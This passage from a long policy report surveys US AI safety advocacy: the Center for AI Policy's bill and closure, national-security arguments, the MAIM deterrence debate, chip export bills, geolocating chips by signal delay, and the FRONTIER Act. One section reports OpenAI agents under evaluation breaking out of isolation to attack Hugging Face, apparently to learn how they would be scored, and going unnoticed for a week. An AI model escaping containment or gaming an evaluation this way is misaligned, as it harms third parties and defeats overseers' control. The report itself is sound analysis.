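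The remaining route is to add the idea to a bill that Congress has to pass. The advocate gives an aide a short provision to insert, then keeps checking that nobody has removed it. Several offices invited the Center to suggest AI safety measures for the defence and spending bills for fiscal year 2026, and it submitted fifteen. The Center had closed by the time Congress finished that defence bill in December 2025, so it could no longer press for its proposals.

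### The Responsible AI Act and the smaller plan

The Center's own bill was the Responsible AI Act. It published the first edition in April 2024, and a year later it revised the text to appeal to Republicans, giving more of the work to private auditors and less to government officials. The bill would have applied to the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the hardware behind them. Its main parts were:

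- a licensing system, in which private auditors would have to examine a new system and a small government office could block its release if it found the audit inadequate
- security standards for the largest data centres, a duty on them to know who their customers are, and quarterly reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips
- liability for catastrophic harm, with a right for the federal government to sue, and for groups of victims who had together suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage
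- emergency powers to act at once against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control
- an office to track trends in AI and advise the rest of the government.

The case for compulsory audits was that they would give auditors bargaining power. Companies that invite outside evaluators can limit what those evaluators see, and Green-Lowe complained that most evaluations were done in a hurry on preview versions of a model. If a company couldn't release its model without a satisfactory audit, the auditor could insist on proper access. Liability would cover what the auditors missed. It would be "joint and several", meaning that victims could recover everything from any one of the parties at fault, so a developer couldn't escape by leaving the risky part of the business to a partner with no money.

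The emergency powers were meant for a crisis that unfolds over days or weeks, too fast for Congress to pass an ordinary law but slow enough for the government to respond. Green-Lowe feared that without clear legal authority, officials in such a crisis would either hesitate or overreact, for example by nationalising every advanced AI company.

The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to be able to order a pause in AI development, though it didn't ask for one. In its August 2023 launch announcement, it called this a "stop button for AI" and said governments would probably need to prevent unsafe development for several years. Green-Lowe pointed out that the government had no list of the country's data centres. He thought it would need at least several months to hire experts and find out who owned the chips before it could carry out a pause.

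Aides also asked whether such a law would hand the lead to China. Green-Lowe answered that the audits would slow American companies less than better security would slow the flow of American technology to China. He added that a race matters only if the winner can control what it builds and if a testing delay of about three weeks would be enough to lose the race. He thought it very unlikely that both were true.

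He expected the bill to catch many of the flaws most likely to cause accidental disasters over the next few years, but accepted that it couldn't guarantee safety or permanently prevent superintelligence. Audits can find only the faults that auditors know how to test for, so the bill's value would have depended on the technical research that some of its supporters had left.

Each year, the Center wrote a smaller plan for the shorter term. The 2025 plan prioritized protection for whistleblowers, cybersecurity, and planning for frontier models, and the Center drafted legislation for each. The Center also endorsed bills to fund voluntary standards and public computing power for researchers, but put less effort into them. Green-Lowe expected those bills to pass whenever Congress found the time, and thought larger groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation were better placed to help.

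### Meetings, edits and laws

Nearly all the figures for the Center's work come from its own staff.

| | What the Center's staff reported |
|---|---|
| Activity | 406 meetings with congressional staff; eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers; 20 events of all kinds; 14 research papers; 46 appearances in the press |
| Response in Congress | Edits accepted in three draft bills; endorsements of about a dozen bills, with the Center quoted by three sponsoring offices; invitations to submit proposals for defence and spending bills |
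| Change in the law | None claimed |

The Center was busy, holding 406 meetings over 23 months, or about 18 a month. Wasil managed 25 to 35 a month by himself, though he was asking when curiosity was at its height. Green-Lowe said the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings would cover only about 50 people, so either he was counting a small group or the Center met many of them less often.

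He conceded that even an unwelcome group can get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because agreeing is easier than refusing. He put more weight on repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, some of whom contacted the Center for advice. Those contacts are better evidence that Congress took the Center seriously, but they are harder to check because he gave no names.

The three accepted edits are the closest the Center came to changing a law, but none of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed the 118th Congress, which sat from 2023 to 2025 and passed unusually few laws. The edits would have strengthened the powers of a safety office, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and given new powers to an agency able to use them. Green-Lowe wouldn't identify the offices, because that would break Washington conventions.

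Some evidence suggests that the Center had influence outside legislation. It endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety, and one of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. According to Green-Lowe, the letter echoed the Center's candidate survey. If so, Kean's office had probably read the survey, though the letter did not oblige the companies to do anything. Congress, however, had spent much of the previous two years on two reports about AI in which the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes dismissing the risk.

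Tristan Williams, a research fellow at the Center, wrote a post about its closure. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the post influenced the choices of at least one donor. Williams thought the Center had made real progress on relationships that might have mattered later, but he said former staff don't really know whether its work made a difference. Wasil thought his own trip had mostly just got aides to think more about AI and give it higher priority. The commenter with experience in Washington doubted even that, because many aides are hired for their skill at seeming to listen.

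The Center failed by its original standard. Larsen wrote in 2023 that its primary goal was to get federal legislation passed, and that he also hoped to widen the range of AI policies that politicians would consider. But two years is a short time to judge a group by laws passed, and Green-Lowe never expected Congress to act on a schedule. He planned to have a familiar proposal and friendly contacts ready in case a disaster prompted Congress to act, as when the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to new banking laws.

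### Why the Center closed

In May 2025 the Center had about $150,000 in cash and needed at least $1.6 million a year, so it could pay its staff only until the end of the month. Its income had fallen by more than half since 2024. Green-Lowe named eight organisations and individuals who had declined to fund it, including the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy. MIRI was also among the eight, although it had made policy its own priority.

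The Center had expanded expecting donations to continue. In 2024 several donors had each promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated at the time that finding a new employee took him about 80 hours and raising the money for a year of that person's salary took one hour, so he hired suitable people as fast as he could find them. Several people who knew the funders later told Tristan Williams that hiring too quickly was probably the Center's most serious mistake. Some staff didn't fit their roles, the team lacked technical expertise, and a reorganisation only partly helped.

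Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two of the founding team left early. Larsen had left by spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought the Center too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived. He also preferred research, writing and forecasting to the Center's daily work. He soon returned to writing and forecasting, which weakens his example as evidence that alignment researchers can become lobbyists, though he continued to advise on legislation.

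Some readers of the fundraising appeal suspected that his departure was the real reason the money stopped, since donors had known and trusted him. Green-Lowe came to agree. One reader, who worked in government relations, suggested that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their wealthy backers had scared off donors. Another was wary of giving to any organisation that all the large funders had rejected, because funders often know things they have good reason not to publish.

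The funders told Green-Lowe only that they had better uses for the money, that politics no longer looked like an effective route, or that others had advised against the Center. One major donor did describe a method, which was to estimate how much good a group's laws would do and then consider how close they came to passing. Green-Lowe thought the Center should do well on this test because its bill would achieve so much if it passed. But the result also depends on the bill's chance of passing. A law that would do ten times as much good as a modest one has only a tenth of the expected benefit if it is a hundred times less likely to pass.

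He didn't think the Center could survive on a smaller budget. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress, and he argued that the lobbyists needed support from its policy experts, organisers and communications staff. Some readers were persuaded, and one donated $10,000, but donations of that size couldn't replace the large funders.

### Can advocacy backfire?

Tristan Williams began by assuming that funders were against advocacy in general. After talking to people who knew them, he concluded that most would support it but set a very high standard, because a bad advocate can do more harm than a bad researcher. A failed research project usually wastes only time and money. (Advocacy receives a small share of AI safety funding.)

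Green-Lowe's own argument for advocacy helps to show what the funders fear. He described the expected value of work on AI policy roughly as:

value = quality of the ideas × power of the advocacy

He argued for more advocates because even excellent ideas achieve almost nothing if the power behind them is close to zero. But quality can also be negative. A powerful campaign for a harmful law is worse than a weak one, so a funder who isn't sure which kind of law a group will support has a reason to hold back.

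The funders fear bad law partly because it would last. Congress has repealed less than one law outright per two-year term, on average, so a clumsy set of AI rules could stay in force long after the technology had changed. Tristan Williams answered that critics should say which provisions worried them, and that Congress could give a law an expiry date or require itself to renew it. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad law but would also weaken a good one, and the Center had chosen to work on Congress because its laws last.

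Funders also worry about polarisation. If voters associate AI safety with one party, the other may oppose it automatically, and few bills can pass the Senate without support from both. The Center's staff replied that they had built relationships with offices in both parties, and that AI would become a political issue whether or not safety groups lobbied. The second reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because clumsy advocacy can still make the issue partisan sooner. So far, concern about AI seems to remain bipartisan. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that both Republicans and Democrats described their anxieties at a House subcommittee roundtable on AI in April 2026.

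A weaker objection is that advocates compete for aides' limited time, so a mediocre group may take a meeting that a better one could have used. Tristan Williams thought a good meeting was more likely to create interest in the next, citing Foster, who went to other AI safety events after the Center's exhibition. Foster is a physicist by training and might well have gone anyway. A bad meeting could also reduce interest in later ones. Wasil, who had gone to Washington on his own initiative, said that if he did it again, he would first write down the possible harms and ask others to check his reasoning.

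Advocates who wait can also miss opportunities. Green-Lowe believed that AI safety groups had wasted one in the spring of 2023, when warnings from well-known scientists and executives alarmed Congress, because the groups had neither a bill to offer nor people to promote it. In its last weeks, the Center compiled a package of internal documents for any group that wanted to continue its work. The sort of opportunity it had been preparing for came in August 2026, about a year after it closed, when members of the House asked the Speaker to hold immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The request came after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had hacked other organisations (Office of Rep. Casar's *Letter to Speaker Johnson requesting AI hearings* (2026)).

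## Why do they argue from national security, and what do they propose on that ground?

The hacks that led members of the House to ask for hearings in August 2026 were breaches of computer security as well as failures to control AI models. Several AI safety groups describe their whole concern as a matter of national security, partly for practical reasons. Congress already has committees, staff and a yearly bill for defence, and the Commerce Department can already restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. A lawmaker who dislikes regulating business may still vote to keep weapons from terrorists or chips from China's military.

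Many advocates also think it is correct to describe AI risk as a national security issue. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology and calls a national security lens the most effective way to view its dangers. But "national security" covers several threats. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and a measure that reduces one can make another worse.

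### The threats behind the phrase

The risk of AI-assisted biological attack has the least direct evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that an AI system could supply the knowledge a terrorist group lacks. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members had limited expertise but killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. By early 2025, some models without safeguards already scored above experts on many virology tests. But answering questions about viruses is easier than making one, so these scores don't show how much a model would help an amateur in a real laboratory.

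The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. According to Mint, the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair reportedly held emergency briefings with bank executives in spring 2026 about the risks from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. The security firm Irregular found that a model from the Chinese company Z.AI could carry out complex attacks in simulations. Defenders can also use such models to find and repair flaws, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems often go years without software updates, which favours the attacker.

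A spy might also steal a frontier model, or the knowledge needed to build one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all frontier labs in the United States are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. The court cases support a narrower claim. Mint reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, had hidden an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Both cases concern secrets about AI rather than a finished model.

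China can also obtain American chips that it isn't allowed to buy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.

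Another concern is that China will take the lead in AI. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told a House committee in April 2026 that American models were still ahead. Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. That average does not show how the gap has changed over time, and a model's abilities are only one part of military or economic strength.

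Loss of control was mostly a matter of theory and laboratory tests until July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them, so this was a loss of control on a small scale. The incident is strong evidence that a leading lab can fail to notice what its agents are doing, though we can infer little from it about whether people could stop a much more capable system.

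These threats call for different remedies. Better computer security at a lab would hinder spies but wouldn't help a developer control its own model. Building models faster might preserve the American lead but also leave less time to test them. A group that argues from national security therefore has to say which threat it puts first when the remedies conflict.

### The Action Fund and the AI Policy Network

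The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund) describes its mission as keeping the United States ahead in AI while guarding against the dangers that AI poses to national security. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, was a chief of staff on Capitol Hill and helped shape the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, according to the fund's *Action Fund Team*.

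Besides support for chipmakers, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asks for a registry of cutting-edge AI chips and for "geofencing", which would make a chip unusable in an unauthorised country. It wants a public-private foundation to help the Bureau of Industry and Security enforce export controls, and a requirement that providers of advanced models know who their customers are. It also wants the United States to lead an international network of government AI safety institutes, a proposal that treats other countries as partners. The Fund's tone was more competitive in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, which urged the government to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology".

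Mark Beall, who presents the AI Policy Network's security argument, used to make AI policy at the Pentagon. Before joining the group, he also co-wrote a report on frontier AI risks for the State Department and led Amazon's cloud programme for the defence industry, according to Starr. In his 2025 speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall said the United States was in two races, one with China for economic and military supremacy, and the other humanity's race against time to stay in control of superintelligence. He said that "we must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second".

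Beall proposed measures for each race. To protect the country, he wanted tighter export controls, an end to research partnerships with Chinese institutions that have military ties, and alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted deregulation, faster military use of AI and more sales of American AI to allies. To prepare for worse, he called for classified tests of whether models could escape control or help make weapons. He also wanted a treaty with China, because he thought neither country knew how to build advanced AI that it could reliably steer. He said the AGI race could not be won, "only survived", and that it might already be too late for export controls alone to be enough.

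Beall described the two races to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, according to Nimitz Tech. Some members responded to the second race. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The roles were almost reversed at the House roundtable of April 2026. Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge, according to the Office of Rep. Min. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the race might be "engineering our own destruction".

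The AI Policy Network pays to lobby security committees. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, counted $349,000 in spending over the first three quarters of 2025. Of that, $85,000 went to an outside firm, Skyline Capitol, to lobby the committees that deal with intelligence and surveillance. The firm's stated subject was the risk from "uncontrolled superintelligence", so the group was lobbying security committees about loss of control.

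### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the fullest attempt to turn the security argument into a plan. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. In CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Krovi called its recommendations the boldest and most implementable approach so far and urged policymakers to act on them.

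The plan has three parts, and deterrence is the most original. Hendrycks and colleagues reason as follows:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every rival. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger as well.
2. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.
3. They also have the means. In rising order of severity, they could spy on the project, disrupt it secretly, attack its computers openly, bomb its data centres or threaten something else the state values.
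4. Protecting the project would be very hard. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray it.
5. A government that understands all this will expect its project to fail and won't make an open bid for superintelligence.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. A state holds back under MAD because its victim would retaliate, and under MAIM because its rivals would strike before it finished the project.

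They believe the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and they think people would probably lose control of such a process by default.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff already exists but needs to be maintained. They propose that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that a rival doesn't attack one that only runs consumer services. Governments would agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union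 agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to allow time for verification, and don't expect it to last for decades.

The second part, nonproliferation, deals with terrorists and small hostile states, because threats may not deter them. It includes tracking AI chips, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model) and safeguarding against misuse. The third part, competitiveness, includes making advanced chips at home, adopting AI in the armed forces and admitting more foreign AI scientists.

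Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. They also reject a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had recommended, because China could see the site from space and would respond before the project succeeded. Their position therefore differs both from MIRI's and from that of people who want the United States to win the race outright.

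The Action Fund's published priorities include the second and third parts but not sabotage. The group now also advertises a "new proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation" on its website. Critics of MAIM stress the danger of escalation above all others.

### Would the threat work?

Many published critics accept that states might sabotage each other's projects but doubt that the threat would keep anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the plan against a list of criteria from deterrence theory and finds that it fails several. One is the red line, the action that triggers a response. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A foreign government would have to judge these steps from a distance, though even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues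 hope that the threat of sabotage would win inspection rights, but MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford compares such sabotage with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is clear because a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. They also reject the objection that a recursion might be over within days or weeks, because most projections give it months to years. Spying could provide the first information, and inspections could follow. This answers the charge of circularity if the spying is good enough, but a government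 would still have to decide whether to attack using incomplete intelligence.

MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can go back to earlier versions of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly.

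A simple calculation shows why delay may not be enough. Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses C if rivals sabotage it, and the chance that sabotage stops the project is s. A state that weighs gains and losses equally will hold back only if:

s × C > (1 − s) × G

If G and C are equal, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time. If G is 100 times C, as it might be when the prize is permanent dominance, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time. Real leaders may be more cautious than this, and MIRI accepts that fear of failure could hold them back even if sabotage were less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further difficulty raised by a group at RAND, the security research organisation. A state that gives up its project loses it anyway, so being sabotaged leaves it little worse off, which makes C very small.

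To raise C, a rival would have to threaten things other than the AI project. MIRI warns that a plan to make projects fail would then become a plan to punish the state behind them, which would increase the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the tension comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also say the plan would be useful even if a state continued its project, because the state would have to spend money on defending it that could otherwise go to research. This is a more modest claim than the original one, that states "must assume" rivals will disable their project before it nears completion.

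*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds a risk of escalation both in a race to AGI and in a standoff that slows one. It adds that a long standoff could make AI itself more dangerous, because each state would want systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals, and these qualities could encourage a system to seek power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is less pessimistic and suggests that such a standoff "may be a default". The standoff would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt what the other was doing, and governments could improve both abilities.

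Even advocates who share the security framing disagree about attacks on data centres. Beall called talk of bombing them irresponsible. He wanted to speed up Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, partly to protect the country from attack on the way to AGI. Under MAIM, a shield over American data centres would weaken the deterrent, because rivals could no longer be sure of disabling them. MIRI's Yudkowsky has also supported the use of force, writing in TIME in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. As an alternative to MAIM, MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than research.

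### Export controls and the chip bills

Of the proposals made on security grounds, those on chips have come closest to becoming law. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, by licensing each sale, recording each resale and employing enough inspectors to visit the buyers.

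American policy has been looser in practice. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records released by a House committee chairman in November 2026 showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. A Chinese company could also rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026.

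Three bills would go further, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes their contents in early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China and other countries of concern of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Nvidia and its competitors lose possible sales |
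| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Chipmakers and their customers must install and run a tracking system |
| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking tools for China, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying US rules to foreign companies | Toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China, sell less there |

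Reports differ on how long the main ban, the AI OVERWATCH Act's block on sales, would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would make it permanent.

All three bills were on course to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland. But as of 4 December, the negotiators had not published the final text, both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. The defence bill also faced disputes over total defence spending and military action against Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

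The measure could also have been defeated late. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. It would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies could. This time Nvidia was in a weaker position. US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. Trump had also repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

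A former congressman argues against the bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He expects chip controls to help Huawei in the same way. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a warning about controls that allies don't share, but the Huawei figures are weaker support because they don't show how much of the growth American controls caused.

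### How signal delay can locate a chip

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the required security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had also questioned whether chip tracking was possible, but in the week of the Senate hearing on 3 December it announced that some cloud customers abroad would have to use its software to track the location of their processors. The Chip Security Act would accept different kinds of tracking, and Hendrycks and colleagues favour one that measures signal delay.

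In a typical design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through air and about 200 km through glass fibre. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

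- at full light speed: 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
- through fibre: 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Only the first figure is guaranteed, because a smuggler might use a radio link that is faster than fibre. The chip will usually be much closer than either figure, since cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to compute its answer.

If the server is in Singapore, a valid reply within 10 milliseconds shows that whatever holds the key is outside mainland China, because the nearest part of the mainland is more than 2,000 km away. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves almost nothing, because it allows a distance of 6,000 km, which includes Beijing. The chip might be there, or it might be in Singapore on a slow connection. The method is useful against cheats because extra delay can make a chip look further away but never nearer.

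Using several servers in different places would narrow down the chip's location. Hendrycks and colleagues think the method could place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country in most cases. Accuracy within hundreds of kilometres is easier to achieve. A reply would have to arrive within about 0.7 milliseconds to guarantee that a chip is within 100 km of a single server, so the server would need to be close and the chip would need to respond very quickly.

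Even a perfect measurement locates only the key, so someone who extracted the key could respond from Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, and an inspector then has to find out why. The test also can't show who is using the chip or what for. A chip in Singapore rented by a Chinese lab would pass every time, which is why the AI OVERWATCH Act deals with remote access separately. And a tracked chip keeps working wherever it goes unless the government also requires the geofencing that the Action Fund wants.

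### Does the argument feed a race with China?

The security framing reaches both parties. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, backed the restrictions. The framing also gives the government a reason to examine what AI labs are building. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes protecting leading AI companies' trade secrets and monitoring the technology they are developing as national security interests that need not conflict.

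But people who oppose restrictions can use the same framing. The former congressman in Townhall also wants to win the race with China, and concludes that America should sell more chips. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said that if killer robots are inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese. President Trump rejects a slowdown partly because he thinks the United States must beat China. The Action Fund may get the administration to consider safety measures by telling it to stay ahead in the race, but doing so also repeats the main argument against slowing down.

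In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere.

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy doubted that about three weeks of testing would make America lose the AI race. Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, about ten times as long, which supports his view. The comparison is rough, because every new model would need its own test and the lead could shrink. He also argued that winning helps only a country that can control the result, and that argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

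Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "no one can win the AI arms race" at a Future of Life Institute event in Washington in September 2026. According to Common Dreams (2026), he thinks American safeguards would also slow dangerous development in China, because Chinese models benefit from American technology. He wants the United States to adopt them now, partly to show that it is serious about an international agreement. Although he wants the race to end, Casar also supports export controls on chips. Whether these controls make anyone safer from loss of control depends on whether American labs use their lead for testing or to build the next model sooner.

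Arguing from national security can also lead to suspicion of foreign researchers. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, called AI companies' access to sensitive information "a national security threat", and Mint reports that her group's concerns include foreign nationals who work at those companies. But alignment research depends on some of these foreign researchers. The Action Fund asks for easier immigration for skilled workers, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of the top researchers for an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals.

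It is hard to say how much of the support in Congress comes from the security framing. A survey experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to read either the security argument or another argument, such as one about public safety or jobs, and then asking both groups about the same policy. Remarks at hearings and lists of supporters can't separate the argument's effect from that of events such as the Nvidia scandal. They also don't show what lawmakers think they are supporting. Banks now backs the AI OVERWATCH Act, but his GAIN AI Act of the previous year would have given American companies priority access to the most advanced chips, which could have helped American labs build more powerful models faster.

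## What rules do they want for AI developers?

AI safety groups want rules beyond chip controls, which affect who can build a frontier model but don't make American labs test their models, report accidents or delay releases. The mildest proposals would protect employees who report dangers, and the strictest would ban superintelligence worldwide. Government testing, outside audits and the power to stop a release fall in between.

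Many of these ideas appear in H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, introduced the bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 23 July 2026, just after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest set of federal AI rules proposed so far. The column quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI expert at the University of Louisville, calling the bill a "positive step".

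### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 of them a second, so 100,000 of these chips running at half their top speed would reach the threshold in a little over three weeks:

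10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

A company's duties depend on its tier, which is based on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous 36 months. The company must also meet the duties of all lower tiers.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
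| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Register; publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report regularly on risks from models used internally |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company has to pass both tests to move up a tier. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on a frontier model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to write a risk framework or hire an auditor.

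A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years, and the law would not cover it at all.

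### From the June draft to the November rewrite

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that he and Trahan released on 4 June. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

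Both texts would require large developers to publish a risk framework, and both rely on private verifiers that the government licenses. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, shows that the sponsors changed a lot in seven weeks.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system | CAISI, which the draft would establish in law | A new Under Secretary; no mention of CAISI |
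| Federal money | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 | None authorised; fees pay for the register of developers |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Very large developers only |
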